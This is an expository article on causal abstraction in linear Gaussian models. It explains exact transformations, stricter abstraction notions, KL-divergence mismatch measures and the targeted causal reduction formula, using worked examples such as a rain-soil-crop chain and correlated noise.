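# Causal abstraction in linear Gaussian models: when a coarse causal model's distributions match a detailed one

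## What does it mean for a coarse causal model to agree with a detailed one?

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system that can be used to predict both what a passive observer would see and what would happen if someone intervened. Most systems can be described by more than one such model. A physicist could in principle describe a litre of gas with an equation for the motion of each of its roughly $10^{22}$ molecules, while an engineer describes the same gas by its temperature and pressure. *Causal abstraction* is the study of how such descriptions relate to each other. Its basic question is when a coarse model with few variables gives the same predictions about interventions as a detailed model with many. The detailed model may describe a climate, a brain, a computer simulation or, in recent work, a trained neural network.

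When the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), we can use ordinary matrix algebra to check whether the coarse model agrees with the detailed one. Definitions that look difficult in the general case then reduce to a few sums.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, giving each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out. Suppose a field has rainfall $X_1$, soil moisture $X_2$ and crop growth $X_3$, each measured as a deviation from its average:

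$$X_1 = U_1,\qquad X_2 = 2X_1 + U_2,\qquad X_3 = 3X_2 + U_3 .$$

The noise terms $U_1, U_2, U_3$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The equations describe causation in one direction only. Wetting the soil does not cause rain, even though the second equation can be solved for $X_1$.

With more variables it is easier to stack them in a vector and write $X = AX + U + i$. Entry $A_{jk}$ is the direct effect of variable $k$ on variable $j$, and $i$ is a vector of constants that an experimenter adds, zero when nobody intervenes. Solving for $X$ gives

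$$X = (I-A)^{-1}(U+i).$$

The matrix $(I-A)^{-1}$ adds up effects along all paths. In the field example, $X_3 = 6U_1 + 3U_2 + U_3$ when nobody intervenes, and the coefficient 6 is the product of the coefficients 2 and 3 along the path from rain to crops.

Textbook definitions usually rule out cycles and correlated noise. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, allow both and require only that, with probability one, the equations have a unique solution under every intervention the model covers. For a linear model with constants added, $I-A$ must therefore be invertible.

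A *hard intervention* sets a variable to a fixed value and so cuts it off from its causes. A greenhouse controller that holds soil moisture at 1, written $\mathrm{do}(X_2=1)$, replaces the second equation with $X_2 = 1$, and rain no longer affects the crops. A *shift intervention* adds a constant to a variable's equation and leaves its causes in place. Irrigation adds $i_2$ to the second equation, giving $X_2 = 2X_1 + U_2 + i_2$, and a wet week still makes the soil wetter than a dry one.

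The choice between hard interventions and shifts matters when an experimenter intervenes on many variables at once. If hard interventions fix both rainfall and soil moisture, the value chosen for rainfall does not affect crop growth, because the intervention on moisture masks it. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) uses shifts because such masking becomes more likely as the number of variables grows. With shifts, every intervention still affects crop growth, which changes by $6i_1 + 3i_2 + i_3$.

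Some facts about Gaussians do much of the work later on. Any linear combination of jointly Gaussian variables is again Gaussian. Soil moisture, $2U_1 + U_2$, therefore has a Gaussian *marginal distribution* (its distribution taken by itself, whatever the other variables do) with mean 0 and variance $4+1=5$. Crop growth has variance $36+9+1=46$. The *conditional distribution* of one variable given a known value of another is Gaussian too, and its mean is a linear function of the known value:

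$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=z] = \mu_Y + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(Y,Z)}{\operatorname{var}(Z)}\,(z-\mu_Z),\qquad \operatorname{var}(Y\mid Z=z) = \operatorname{var}(Y) - \frac{\operatorname{cov}(Y,Z)^2}{\operatorname{var}(Z)} .$$

The conditional variance does not depend on $z$. For crop growth given soil moisture, the slope is $15/5 = 3$ and the variance is $46 - 225/5 = 1$, which recovers the third structural equation. But a conditional distribution does not always match a causal equation. For rainfall given soil moisture, the slope is $2/5$, so expected rainfall is 0.4 units above average when soil moisture is one unit above average, even though irrigating the soil produces no rain.

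A shift changes the means by $(I-A)^{-1}i$ and leaves every variance and covariance unchanged. A hard intervention usually changes the variances as well. For example, fixing rainfall reduces the variance of soil moisture from 5 to 1.

### Exact transformations

Comparing the two models requires a *summary map* $\tau$, a function that computes the coarse variables from the detailed ones. In the field example, $\tau$ could keep soil moisture $Z$ and crop growth $Y$ and drop rainfall. Running the detailed model many times and applying $\tau$ to each run gives samples from the *push-forward distribution*, $\tau_\#[P_X]$. Each intervention $i$ on the detailed model has its own push-forward distribution, $\tau_\#[P_X^{(i)}]$.

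So far this is only a collection of distributions with labels attached. There may be no causal model over $Z$ and $Y$ that generates them. In the field there is one:

$$Z = R_1 + j,\qquad Y = 3Z + R_0,$$

with independent Gaussian noise terms $R_1$ (variance 5) and $R_0$ (variance 1), and a shift $j$ on the cause. What remains is to say which coarse shift corresponds to which detailed shifts. That is the job of the *intervention map* $\omega$, which here is $\omega(i_1,i_2) = 2i_1 + i_2$. A unit of extra rain counts double because it raises soil moisture by two units.

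Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

$$\tau_\#\big[P_X^{(i)}\big] = P_{\text{coarse}}^{(\omega(i))} .$$

A diagram shows the same condition, with interventions running across and summaries running down:

$$\begin{array}{ccc}
P_X & \xrightarrow{\;\;i\;\;} & P_X^{(i)}\\[4pt]
{\scriptstyle\tau}\big\downarrow & & \big\downarrow{\scriptstyle\tau}\\[4pt]
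P_{\text{coarse}} & \xrightarrow{\;\omega(i)\;} & P_{\text{coarse}}^{(\omega(i))}
\end{array}$$

One can intervene on the detailed model and then summarise the outcome, or summarise first and carry out the translated intervention on the coarse model. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes these two routes, and the diagram *commutes* if they end at the same distribution. They do in the field example, so someone who cares only about moisture and crops can ignore rain. Shifts $i_1$ and $i_2$ give soil moisture a mean of $2i_1+i_2$ and leave its variance at 5, and the shift $j = 2i_1+i_2$ gives $Z$ the same mean and variance. In both models, the target is three times the cause plus noise of variance 1.

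Rubenstein and colleagues put two conditions on the intervention map. It must be surjective, meaning that every coarse intervention has at least one detailed counterpart. Otherwise the coarse model would include interventions that nobody could carry out. The map must also preserve the order of interventions. One hard intervention precedes another if the second sets the same variables to the same values and possibly sets more, so an experimenter could move from the first to the second without undoing anything.

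The ordering condition prevents an intervention map from pairing no intervention on the detailed model with an intervention on the coarse one. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example with two causes that always cancel, $X_2 = -X_1$, and a coarse variable equal to their sum. Without any intervention, the sum is always 0, just as it is under a hard intervention that sets the coarse variable to 0. An intervention map without the ordering condition could therefore pair the two, and every distribution would still match. Kekić and colleagues, who work with shift interventions, require both $\omega$ and $\tau$ to be surjective but omit the ordering condition.

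Whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions are allowed, as well as on the two models and the summary map. Suppose the experimenter in the field may also fix rainfall at a value $x$. Soil moisture then has mean $2x$ and variance 1. A shift on $Z$ leaves its variance at 5, and a hard intervention on $Z$ reduces it to 0, so neither kind of coarse intervention matches. The transformation is therefore no longer exact, even though the models and the summary map have not changed. Allowing coarse interventions that change the variance of $Z$ could restore exactness, but it would make the coarse model less simple.

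An averaging example from the same paper has this dependence too. It has $n$ causes that linearly influence $m$ effects, and its coarse variables are the average cause and the average effect. The transformation is exact if each cause has the same total effect $a$, summed over all the effects. The coefficient from average cause to average effect is then $an/m$. (Rubenstein and colleagues print $a/m$, omitting the $n$ that Beckers and Halpern restore.) The allowed interventions set all the causes at once, or all the effects, or everything. Setting a single cause would fix one term of the average and leave the others random, which no hard intervention on the average can reproduce. Outside the linear examples, total cholesterol fails as a cause of heart disease because diets can raise it in ways that have opposite effects on the disease.

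Exact transformations compose. Let $\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$ take a detailed model to an intermediate model $M$, and let $\tau_2$ and $\omega_2$ take $M$ to a coarse model $H$. For any allowed intervention $i$ on the detailed model,

$$(\tau_2\circ\tau_1)_\#\big[P_X^{(i)}\big] = (\tau_2)_\#\big[P_M^{(\omega_1(i))}\big] = P_H^{(\omega_2(\omega_1(i)))} .$$

This is nearly the whole proof of Lemma 5 in Rubenstein and colleagues' paper. The only remaining step is to check that $\omega_2\circ\omega_1$ is surjective and preserves order, which follows because $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ both do. The lemma lets us check a stack of levels, say from molecules to cells to organs, by comparing only neighbouring levels. However, if the upper step is exact only for some of the interventions on $M$, the stack is exact only for the detailed interventions that $\omega_1$ sends to them.

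Rubenstein and colleagues show that dropping a single variable is exact if the variable affects no others, or if the model has no cycles and nobody intervenes on that variable. By the lemma, one can repeat this step to remove any number of such variables. Dropping a shared cause generally leaves its effects with correlated noise, which is why their definition has to allow it. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, prove that abstractions compose in a much wider setting, using category theory, the general mathematics of structure and composition.

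### Stricter notions of abstraction

An exact transformation compares only distributions. Beckers and Halpern object that a convenient choice of distributions can hide real differences between models, and they propose a series of stricter notions, all for hard interventions.

Their main change is to what has to be equal. Write $L^{(i)}(u)$ for the state of the detailed model when the noise takes the value $u$ and somebody performs intervention $i$, and $H^{(j)}(r)$ for the corresponding state of the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern ask for a further function $\tau_U$, from detailed noise to coarse noise, such that

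$$\tau\big(L^{(i)}(u)\big) = H^{(\omega(i))}\big(\tau_U(u)\big)\qquad\text{for every allowed } i \text{ and every } u .$$

A drug trial shows how much stronger the stricter test is. Suppose half of all patients would recover untreated, and the drug cures those who would have stayed ill but prevents the others from recovering. A model in which the drug does nothing has the same distributions, since half the patients recover with or without treatment. It fails the stricter test because no single value of its noise can give a patient different outcomes with and without the drug. Beckers and Halpern prove that the stricter test is equivalent to requiring an exact transformation for every possible distribution of the detailed noise, where the coarse noise distribution may depend on the detailed one.

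In linear models with shifts at both levels, a shift moves the outcome by the same amount whatever the noise, so reversals like the drug's cannot occur. In the field example, $\tau_U(u) = (2u_1+u_2,\;u_3)$ makes the equality hold for every draw of the noise. Kekić and colleagues prove that it also holds for the exact one-cause solutions they derive for linear Gaussian models. Matching distributions is therefore a stronger requirement in this setting than in general.

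A *$\tau$-abstraction* requires equality for every noise setting, and the modeller may no longer choose the intervention map, because $\tau$ determines it. A hard intervention on the detailed model leaves some set of states possible. It has a translation only if $\tau$ maps that set exactly onto the set of states left possible by some hard intervention on the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern use the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the coarse model replaces the individual votes with the number of yes votes in each group. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its count and leaves the other coarse variables free, so this translates into setting the count. Fixing one voter's choice to yes only rules out a count of zero, which doesn't set any coarse variable, so this intervention has no translation and the abstraction cannot include it. Both $\tau$ and $\tau_U$ must also be surjective,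 so that every possibility in the coarse model has a detailed counterpart.

In a *strong* $\tau$-abstraction, the modeller can't choose a convenient list of interventions. Every hard intervention on the coarse model must have a detailed counterpart, and the models must agree under every detailed intervention that $\tau$ can translate. Some sensible summaries fail this requirement. For example, a 100 by 100 grid of black or white pixels could be summarised by two coarse variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Because the halves overlap, the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500, so setting one generally restricts the values the other can take. Beckers and Halpern solve this by replacing the pair with a single count.

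A *constructive* $\tau$-abstraction is a strong one in which each coarse variable comes from a separate group of detailed variables, with any leftover variables ignored. The voting example becomes constructive once we add the missing interventions at both levels. Kekić and colleagues also use the term for shifts, where they further require that the shift on a coarse variable depend only on shifts within its group. The field example meets this requirement when rainfall and soil moisture form the group for $Z$ and crop growth forms the group for $Y$, even though $\tau$ gives rainfall no weight.

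Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to be the most common in practice. They conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive under a few minor technical conditions, which they did not specify. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) later gave examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so any such conditions would have to exclude them. Lorenz and Tull describe the exact transformation as perhaps the first and weakest notion of abstraction in the literature, and see no consensus on which notion suits which situation.

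### Measuring a mismatch

Every definition above requires exact agreement. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables might be preferable to an accurate and complex one, but left approximate agreement to future work. Defining it requires a measure of how far the coarse model's distribution is from the push-forward distribution.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one such number. To compute it for distributions $P$ and $Q$, draw values from $P$, take the logarithm of how much more probable each value is under $P$ than under $Q$, and average. The result is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Kekić and colleagues prefer it to a common alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because it has an explicit formula for Gaussians. In one dimension,

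$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac12\left[\frac{(\mu_Q-\mu_P)^2}{\sigma_Q^2} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_Q^2} - \ln\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_Q^2} - 1\right].$$

The first term penalizes error in the mean, relative to the spread of $Q$, and the rest penalizes error in the variance. If the variances agree and the means differ by one standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Fixing rainfall at $x$ gives soil moisture a mean of $2x$ and a variance of 1. The best available shift on $Z$ matches that mean but keeps a variance of 5. The divergence is about 0.40 with the push-forward distribution as $P$ and the coarse model's as $Q$, and about 1.20 with the roles exchanged. A hard intervention setting $Z$ to $2x$ would also match the mean, but it puts all the probability on a single value, so the divergence from it to the push-forward distribution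 is infinite.

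## Which coarse cause matches a linear Gaussian model exactly?

In the field example the coarse cause was easy to guess. Rain reaches the crops only through the soil, so soil moisture was the natural variable to keep. A climate simulation or a model of the brain may have thousands of variables, and a scientist who wants to explain one outcome usually can't tell by looking which summary of the others will behave like a cause of it. Kekić and colleagues solve this problem for linear Gaussian models. Their Proposition 3.4 gives a formula for a single coarse cause that makes the transformation exact under every shift of the candidate causes. (The proposition also covers uniqueness and the case of several causes, which need further assumptions.)

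The formula is the theoretical basis of *targeted causal reduction* (TCR), a method that learns a few coarse causes of one chosen target. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, call the method target-centred because the modeller starts from a known variable of interest and builds the coarse model around it. The modeller therefore already knows the half of the summary map that defines the target and has to learn only the half that defines the cause.

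### Setting up the problem

Split the detailed variables into a target block $X_0$ and a block $X_\Omega$ of candidate causes. The modeller chooses a target $Y=\tau_0^\top X_0$, a linear combination of the variables in the target block. Shifts act only on the candidate causes, and nothing in the target block affects them:

$$X_\Omega = A_{\Omega\Omega}X_\Omega + U_\Omega + i,\qquad X_0 = A_{00}X_0 + A_{0\Omega}X_\Omega + U_0 .$$

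The matrix $A_{\Omega\Omega}$ contains the effects of the candidate causes on each other, $A_{0\Omega}$ contains their direct effects on the target block, and $A_{00}$ contains the effects inside the target block. The noise terms $U_\Omega$ and $U_0$ are Gaussian with means $\mu_\Omega$ and $\mu_0$, and are independent of each other. Either block may contain cycles as long as $I-A_{\Omega\Omega}$ and $I-A_{00}$ are invertible.

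The coarse cause is a linear combination $Z=\tau_1^\top X_\Omega$, and the coarse model has two equations:

$$Z = R_1 + j,\qquad Y = \alpha Z + \beta + R_0 ,$$

with independent Gaussian noise terms $R_1$ and $R_0$, and a coarse shift $j=\omega_1^\top i$. The task is to find weights $\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$, a slope $\alpha$, a constant $\beta$ and the distribution of the noise so that $(Z,Y)$ has the same distribution in both models whatever $i$ is. The coarse model has no shift on $Y$. Kekić and colleagues leave it out on purpose, so that the cause has to account for every change in the target.

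A chain of four variables will serve as the example:

$$X_1 = U_1+i_1,\quad X_2 = 0.5X_1+U_2+i_2,\quad X_3 = 0.8X_2+U_3+i_3,\quad Y = 2X_3+U_4 .$$

All four noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second and the second into the third gives

$$X_3 = 0.4(U_1+i_1)+0.8(U_2+i_2)+(U_3+i_3).$$

The variance of $X_3$ is therefore $0.16+0.64+1=1.8$, and the variance of $Y$ is $4\times1.8+1=8.2$.

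$X_3$ looks like the right coarse cause to anyone who can see the equations, but someone who can't might try an index instead, such as the sum $S=X_1+X_2+X_3$. The derivation considers both because the sum passes more of the tests than one might expect.

### Without interventions, any linear cause will do

Suppose first that nobody intervenes, and pick any weights $\tau_1$ at all, as long as they aren't all zero. Both $Z$ and $Y$ are linear combinations of Gaussian noise terms, so together they are jointly Gaussian. The distribution of $Y$ given $Z$ therefore has exactly the form of the coarse model's second equation, and it is enough to set

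$$\alpha=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(Y,Z)}{\operatorname{var}(Z)},\qquad \beta=\mathbb{E}[Y]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Z],\qquad \operatorname{var}(R_0)=\operatorname{var}(Y)-\frac{\operatorname{cov}(Y,Z)^2}{\operatorname{var}(Z)},$$

and to give $R_1$ the distribution that $Z$ has in the detailed model. The coarse model then reproduces the joint distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ perfectly.

The sum $S$ has variance 7.85 and covariance 6.4 with $Y$, so the slope is about 0.815 and the residual variance about 2.98. With these values the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero. It is also zero for $X_1$ alone, with slope 0.8 and residual variance 7.56, and for the difference $X_1-X_2$, with slope $-0.96$, even though raising $X_1$ raises $Y$. A passive observer has no grounds for choosing between these and $X_3$, except perhaps that $X_3$ predicts $Y$ with less error, and an exact transformation places no requirement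 on the size of the error.

This argument requires Gaussian noise. Subtracting $\alpha Z$ from $Y$ leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with $Z$, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero correlation implies independence. With other kinds of noise, the remainder can be uncorrelated with $Z$ and still depend on it. The observed distribution would then be evidence against that choice of cause.

### Shifts fix the intervention map

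Now let an experimenter shift the candidate causes. Solving their block of equations gives $X_\Omega=(I-A_{\Omega\Omega})^{-1}(U_\Omega+i)$, and therefore

$$Z=\tau_1^\top(I-A_{\Omega\Omega})^{-1}(U_\Omega+i).$$

A shift moves the mean of $Z$ by $\tau_1^\top(I-A_{\Omega\Omega})^{-1}i$ and leaves its variance alone. In the coarse model, the same shift moves the mean by $\omega_1^\top i$ and also leaves the variance alone. The two agree for every $i$ only if

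$$\omega_1=(I-A_{\Omega\Omega})^{-\top}\tau_1 ,$$

where the superscript $-\top$ stands for the transpose of the inverse. An experimenter doesn't need to try every shift to establish this. Both sides are linear in $i$, so agreement on small shifts around zero extends to large ones, and so does agreement on as many linearly independent shifts as there are candidate causes.

This condition ensures *cause consistency*, meaning that the coarse cause has the same marginal distribution in both models under interventions. For the sum $S$, it gives $\omega_1=(1.9,\,1.8,\,1)$. The first weight is 1.9 because adding one unit to $X_1$ also adds 0.5 to $X_2$ and 0.4 to $X_3$. With these weights, the coarse model predicts the distribution of $S$ correctly under every shift.

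But the formula works for any $\tau_1$. Whatever combination of candidate causes the modeller picks, some intervention map makes that combination's distribution match in the two models. Cause consistency therefore doesn't narrow down the choice of cause. The derivation hasn't yet used the target's response to interventions, and that response distinguishes $X_3$ from the sum.

### The effect on the target fixes the cause

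Solving the target block for $Y$ gives

$$Y=\tau_0^\top(I-A_{00})^{-1}\big(A_{0\Omega}X_\Omega+U_0\big).$$

It helps to write $a=(I-A_{00})^{-\top}\tau_0$. Each entry of $a$ is the amount by which $Y$ would change if somebody added one unit to the corresponding equation in the target block. A shift $i$ on the candidate causes then moves the mean of $Y$ by

$$a^\top A_{0\Omega}(I-A_{\Omega\Omega})^{-1}i .$$

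In the coarse model, the shift moves the mean of $Z$ by $\omega_1^\top i$ and so moves the mean of $Y$ by

$$\alpha\,\omega_1^\top i=\alpha\,\tau_1^\top(I-A_{\Omega\Omega})^{-1}i .$$

These have to be equal for every $i$. Multiplying on the right by $I-A_{\Omega\Omega}$ removes the common factor and leaves

$$\alpha\,\tau_1=A_{0\Omega}^\top a=A_{0\Omega}^\top(I-A_{00})^{-\top}\tau_0 .$$

This is the formula for the coarse cause. (The main statement in Kekić and colleagues' paper has $A_{00}$ where $A_{0\Omega}$ belongs. That can't be right, since with a single target variable and no cycles $A_{00}$ is zero and every weight would vanish. A later proposition in their appendix has the correct version.)

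Only the product $\alpha\tau_1$ appears in the formula, so the scale of $Z$ is arbitrary. Doubling $\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$ and halving $\alpha$ gives the same coarse cause in different units. If the right-hand side is zero, no shift of the candidate causes affects the target, and the coarse model has $\alpha=0$.

In the chain, the target block contains only $Y$, so $A_{00}=0$ and $\tau_0=1$. The direct effects on the target are $A_{0\Omega}=(0,\,0,\,2)$. Scaling $Z$ so that it equals $X_3$ gives

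$$\tau_1=(0,\,0,\,1),\qquad \omega_1=(0.4,\,0.8,\,1),\qquad \alpha=2 .$$

The sum fails here for the first time, as a comparison of what each coarse model predicts for three unit shifts shows:

| Unit shift on | Actual change in mean of $Y$ | Predicted with $Z=X_3$ | Predicted with $Z=S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.55 |
| $X_2$ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.47 |
| $X_3$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.82 |

No single slope makes the sum predict both shifts correctly, because the shift on $X_1$ requires a slope of $0.8/1.9\approx0.42$ and the shift on $X_3$ requires a slope of 2. The same formula also recovers the coarse model of the field, giving $\tau_1=(0,1)$, $\omega_1=(2,1)$ and $\alpha=3$ when rain and soil moisture are the candidate causes.

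### The rest of the joint distribution follows

An exact transformation requires the joint distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ to match, not just the distribution of $Z$ and the mean of $Y$. This also requires *mechanism consistency*, meaning that the two models agree on the distribution of the target given the coarse cause. Only $\beta$ and the variance of $R_0$ can still be chosen at this point, so the conditional distributions may not match.

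Kekić and colleagues check it by writing out the covariance matrix of the detailed model and simplifying the conditional mean and variance. A shorter route is to put the formula for $\alpha\tau_1$ back into the equation for $Y$:

$$Y=a^\top A_{0\Omega}X_\Omega+a^\top U_0=\alpha\,\tau_1^\top X_\Omega+a^\top U_0=\alpha Z+a^\top U_0 .$$

So the coarse equation holds inside the detailed model for every draw of the noise. The remainder $a^\top U_0$ contains only noise from the target block, which is independent of $Z$ under any shift $i$ of the candidate causes. Given $Z=z$, the target is therefore Gaussian with mean $\alpha z+\beta$ and variance $a^\top\Sigma_0a$, where $\beta=a^\top\mu_0$, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance matrix of $U_0$. Neither the conditional mean nor the variance depends on $i$.

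In the chain, $Y$ given $Z=z$ is $\mathcal N(2z,1)$. The general formula for conditional distributions confirms this. $Y$ and $Z$ have variances 8.2 and 1.8 and covariance 3.6, so the slope is $3.6/1.8=2$ and the conditional variance is $8.2-3.6^2/1.8=1$. A unit shift on $X_1$ moves the mean of $Y$ to 0.8 and the mean of $Z$ to 0.4, so the conditional mean becomes $0.8+2(z-0.4)$, which is still $2z$.

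For the sum, a unit shift on $X_3$ changes the conditional mean from $0.815z$ to about $0.815z+1.18$, but the coarse model still uses $0.815z$. The resulting divergence is about 0.24 *nats* (the unit for divergence computed with natural logarithms). All of it comes from the mechanism, since the coarse model gets the distribution of $S$ right.

The identity $Y=\alpha Z+a^\top U_0$ depends only on the equations of the target block, so it holds under any intervention on the candidate causes, not only shifts, provided the experimenter acts without knowing the target's noise. For example, fixing $X_2$ at 0 in the chain reduces the variance of $Z$ from 1.8 to 1. No coarse shift can reproduce this change, and the marginal distributions of $Z$ then differ by about 0.07 nats. But $Y$ given $Z=z$ is still $\mathcal N(2z,1)$. A hard intervention on the candidate causes therefore breaks cause consistency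 but leaves the mechanism intact, as fixing rainfall did in the field.

Intervening on the target block, however, can create a mismatch. Adding one unit to the equation for $Y$ leaves $Z$ unchanged but moves the conditional mean to $2z+1$. This produces a mismatch of 0.5 nats, which no choice of $\omega_1$ can remove because the change does not pass through the cause.

### Why the two sets of weights differ

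The coarse cause is computed from the state of the system using the weights $\tau_1$, and $\omega_1$ gives how far each shift moves it. In the chain, $X_1$ has no weight in $\tau_1$ but a weight of 0.4 in $\omega_1$, so the coarse cause is computed without the value of $X_1$ but still changes when someone shifts $X_1$.

$\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$ differ because $\tau_1$ contains direct effects and $\omega_1$ contains total effects. $X_1$ influences the target only through $X_2$ and $X_3$. Once the value of $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ adds nothing to the prediction of $Y$, and including it would count the same influence twice. A shift on $X_1$ still affects the target, so $\omega_1$ has to include it. Multiplying $\omega_1$ by $\alpha$ gives $(0.8,\,1.6,\,2)$, the total effect of each candidate on the target. If the candidate causes had no influence on each other, $A_{\Omega\Omega}$ would be zero and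 $\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$ would be the same.

"Direct" here means direct from the block of candidate causes into the target block. What happens afterwards inside the target block still counts. Keep the first three equations of the chain and replace the last with two:

$$X_4=2X_3+U_4,\qquad X_5=X_2+0.5X_4+U_5 .$$

Let the target be $X_5$. Adding a unit to $X_4$ raises the target by 0.5, and adding a unit to $X_5$ raises it by 1, so $a=(0.5,\,1)$. Two variables in the candidate block now act directly on variables outside it. $X_2$ acts on $X_5$ with coefficient 1, and $X_3$ acts on $X_4$ with coefficient 2, half of which reaches the target. The formula gives $\alpha\tau_1=(0,\,1,\,1)$. With $\alpha=1$, the coarse cause is $X_2+X_3$ and the intervention weights are $(0.9,\,1.8,\,1)$. The weight on $X_2$ is 1.8 because $X_2$ contributes 1 to the sum directly and 0.8 through $X_3$. This sum is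 not a variable in the detailed model, and an expert might well not have thought of it.

Kekić and colleagues motivate their method with a more natural case from mechanics. Several masses joined by springs move while external forces push them, and the target is the horizontal speed of their centre of mass at the end of the experiment. The spring forces come in equal and opposite pairs, so they cancel in the total. In a simulation with discrete time steps, the total horizontal momentum loses a fixed fraction to friction at each step and gains an amount proportional to the sum of the external horizontal forces. If the external forces stop at some step, the total horizontal momentum at that step is all one needs to know about the past to predict the target. So $\tau_1$ weights the velocities at that step in proportion to the masses and gives earlier velocities no weight. The intervention weights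 $\omega_1$ cover the forces at every earlier step, with less weight on older forces because friction has had longer to reduce their effect.

Kekić and colleagues think this can make the coarse cause hard to interpret. In a long chain, $\tau_1$ has its weight on one variable while $\omega_1$ has weight on all of them, so a reader who looks at only one of the two vectors may misunderstand what $Z$ is. In practice, someone who wants to monitor the cause should measure the variables with weight in $\tau_1$, while someone who wants to change it can act on any variable with weight in $\omega_1$.

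### Correlated noise

The derivation used the independence of $U_0$ and $U_\Omega$ only once, to conclude that the remainder $a^\top U_0$ doesn't depend on $Z$. This assumption needs more attention than Kekić and colleagues give it. Their definition of a causal model explicitly allows correlated noise, and Proposition 3.4 gives a distribution for each noise term separately without mentioning independence. But the proof assumes that the noise covariance is diagonal, which makes all the noise terms independent of each other.

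That is more than the single-cause result needs. Noise terms inside the candidate block can have any correlation with each other, and so can those inside the target block. In the chain, a correlation of 0.5 between $U_1$ and $U_3$ raises the variance of $Z$ from 1.8 to 2.2. The distribution of $Y$ given $Z=z$ remains $\mathcal N(2z,1)$, and $\tau_1$, $\omega_1$ and $\alpha$ don't change. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make the assumption explicit in this weaker form when they extend the uniqueness result to nonlinear models: the noise of the candidate causes must be independent of the noise of the target block, but noise terms within a block may be correlated with each other. Their result also requires the candidates' noise to have a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, which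 Gaussian noise satisfies unless some combination of the noise terms is constant. (With several coarse causes, correlations among the candidates do matter, because the coarse model treats its causes as independent.)

Correlation between the blocks is a real obstacle, and two variables are enough to show it. Let

$$Z=U+i,\qquad Y=Z+W,$$

where $U$ and $W$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Raising $Z$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, so the causal slope is 1. But an observer who sees a high $Z$ should also expect a high $W$. The covariance of $Y$ and $Z$ is $1+0.5=1.5$, so the observed slope is 1.5, and the conditional variance is $3-1.5^2=0.75$.

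To match the detailed model without interventions, the coarse model must have $\alpha=1.5$, $\beta=0$ and residual variance 0.75. Now shift $Z$ by $i$. The mean of both variables rises by $i$, and in the detailed model the conditional mean becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=z]=i+1.5(z-i)=1.5z-0.5i .$$

The coarse model still has $1.5z$. For a unit shift the two lines are 0.5 apart, and the formula for the divergence between Gaussians gives

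$$\frac{0.5^2}{2\times0.75}=\frac{0.25}{1.5}\approx0.17\ \text{nats}.$$

The marginal distribution of $Z$ matches exactly, so the whole mismatch lies in the mechanism. This mismatch grows with the square of the shift, to about 0.67 nats for a shift of two units. It looks much smaller if we compare only the marginal distributions of $Y$. After a unit shift, the coarse model predicts a mean of 1.5 for $Y$ when the true mean is 1, but because $Y$ has a variance of 3, the divergence between the predicted and true marginals is only about 0.04 nats.

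One might hope to do better by giving the coarse model the causal slope. With $\alpha=1$ it predicts the mean of $Y$ correctly under every shift. It then gets the conditional distribution wrong even when nobody intervenes, and with the best choice of residual variance, which is 1, the mismatch is about 0.14 nats under every shift, including none. Slopes in between trade one error against the other. If the shifts have mean 0 and variance $v$, the slope with the lowest average divergence is

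$$\alpha=\frac{1.5+v}{1+v},$$

which is 1.25 for $v=1$ and leaves an average mismatch of about 0.08 nats. The slope that fits best therefore depends on how hard the experimenter pushes, so nobody should read it as a property of the system.

For general linear models one can say precisely when correlated noise is harmful. The identity $Y=\alpha Z+a^\top U_0$ holds regardless of correlations, and the step that fixed $\tau_1$ used only means. The transformation is exact when $a^\top U_0$ is uncorrelated with $Z$, that is, when

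$$\omega_1^\top\operatorname{cov}(U_\Omega,U_0)\,a=0 .$$

If this number isn't zero, no linear coarse cause gives an exact match. It could be zero by coincidence if the target's noise correlated positively with one candidate and negatively with another, in just the right proportions. A small change in any coefficient would then make it nonzero, so a modeller can reasonably rely on it being zero only if the blocks are independent.

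Feedback from the target to its causes has the same effect as correlated noise. Suppose $Y=Z+W$ as before, with $U$ and $W$ now independent, and let the target affect the cause through $Z=0.5Y+U+i$. Solving the two equations gives $Z=2(U+i)+W$, so the target's noise is now part of the cause. The observed slope is 1.2, but the causal slope is still 1. This is why the proposition requires the block of $A$ for the target's effects on the candidate causes to be zero, even though it allows cycles elsewhere.

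### Where the correlation comes from

The independence assumption can fail even when the detailed model is a simulation programmed with independent noise terms, because leaving variables out of the summary can reintroduce correlation. In *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*, Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (2026) work out when this happens in linear models under hard interventions, where an expert has defined a coarse treatment and a coarse outcome but has said nothing about the remaining variables.

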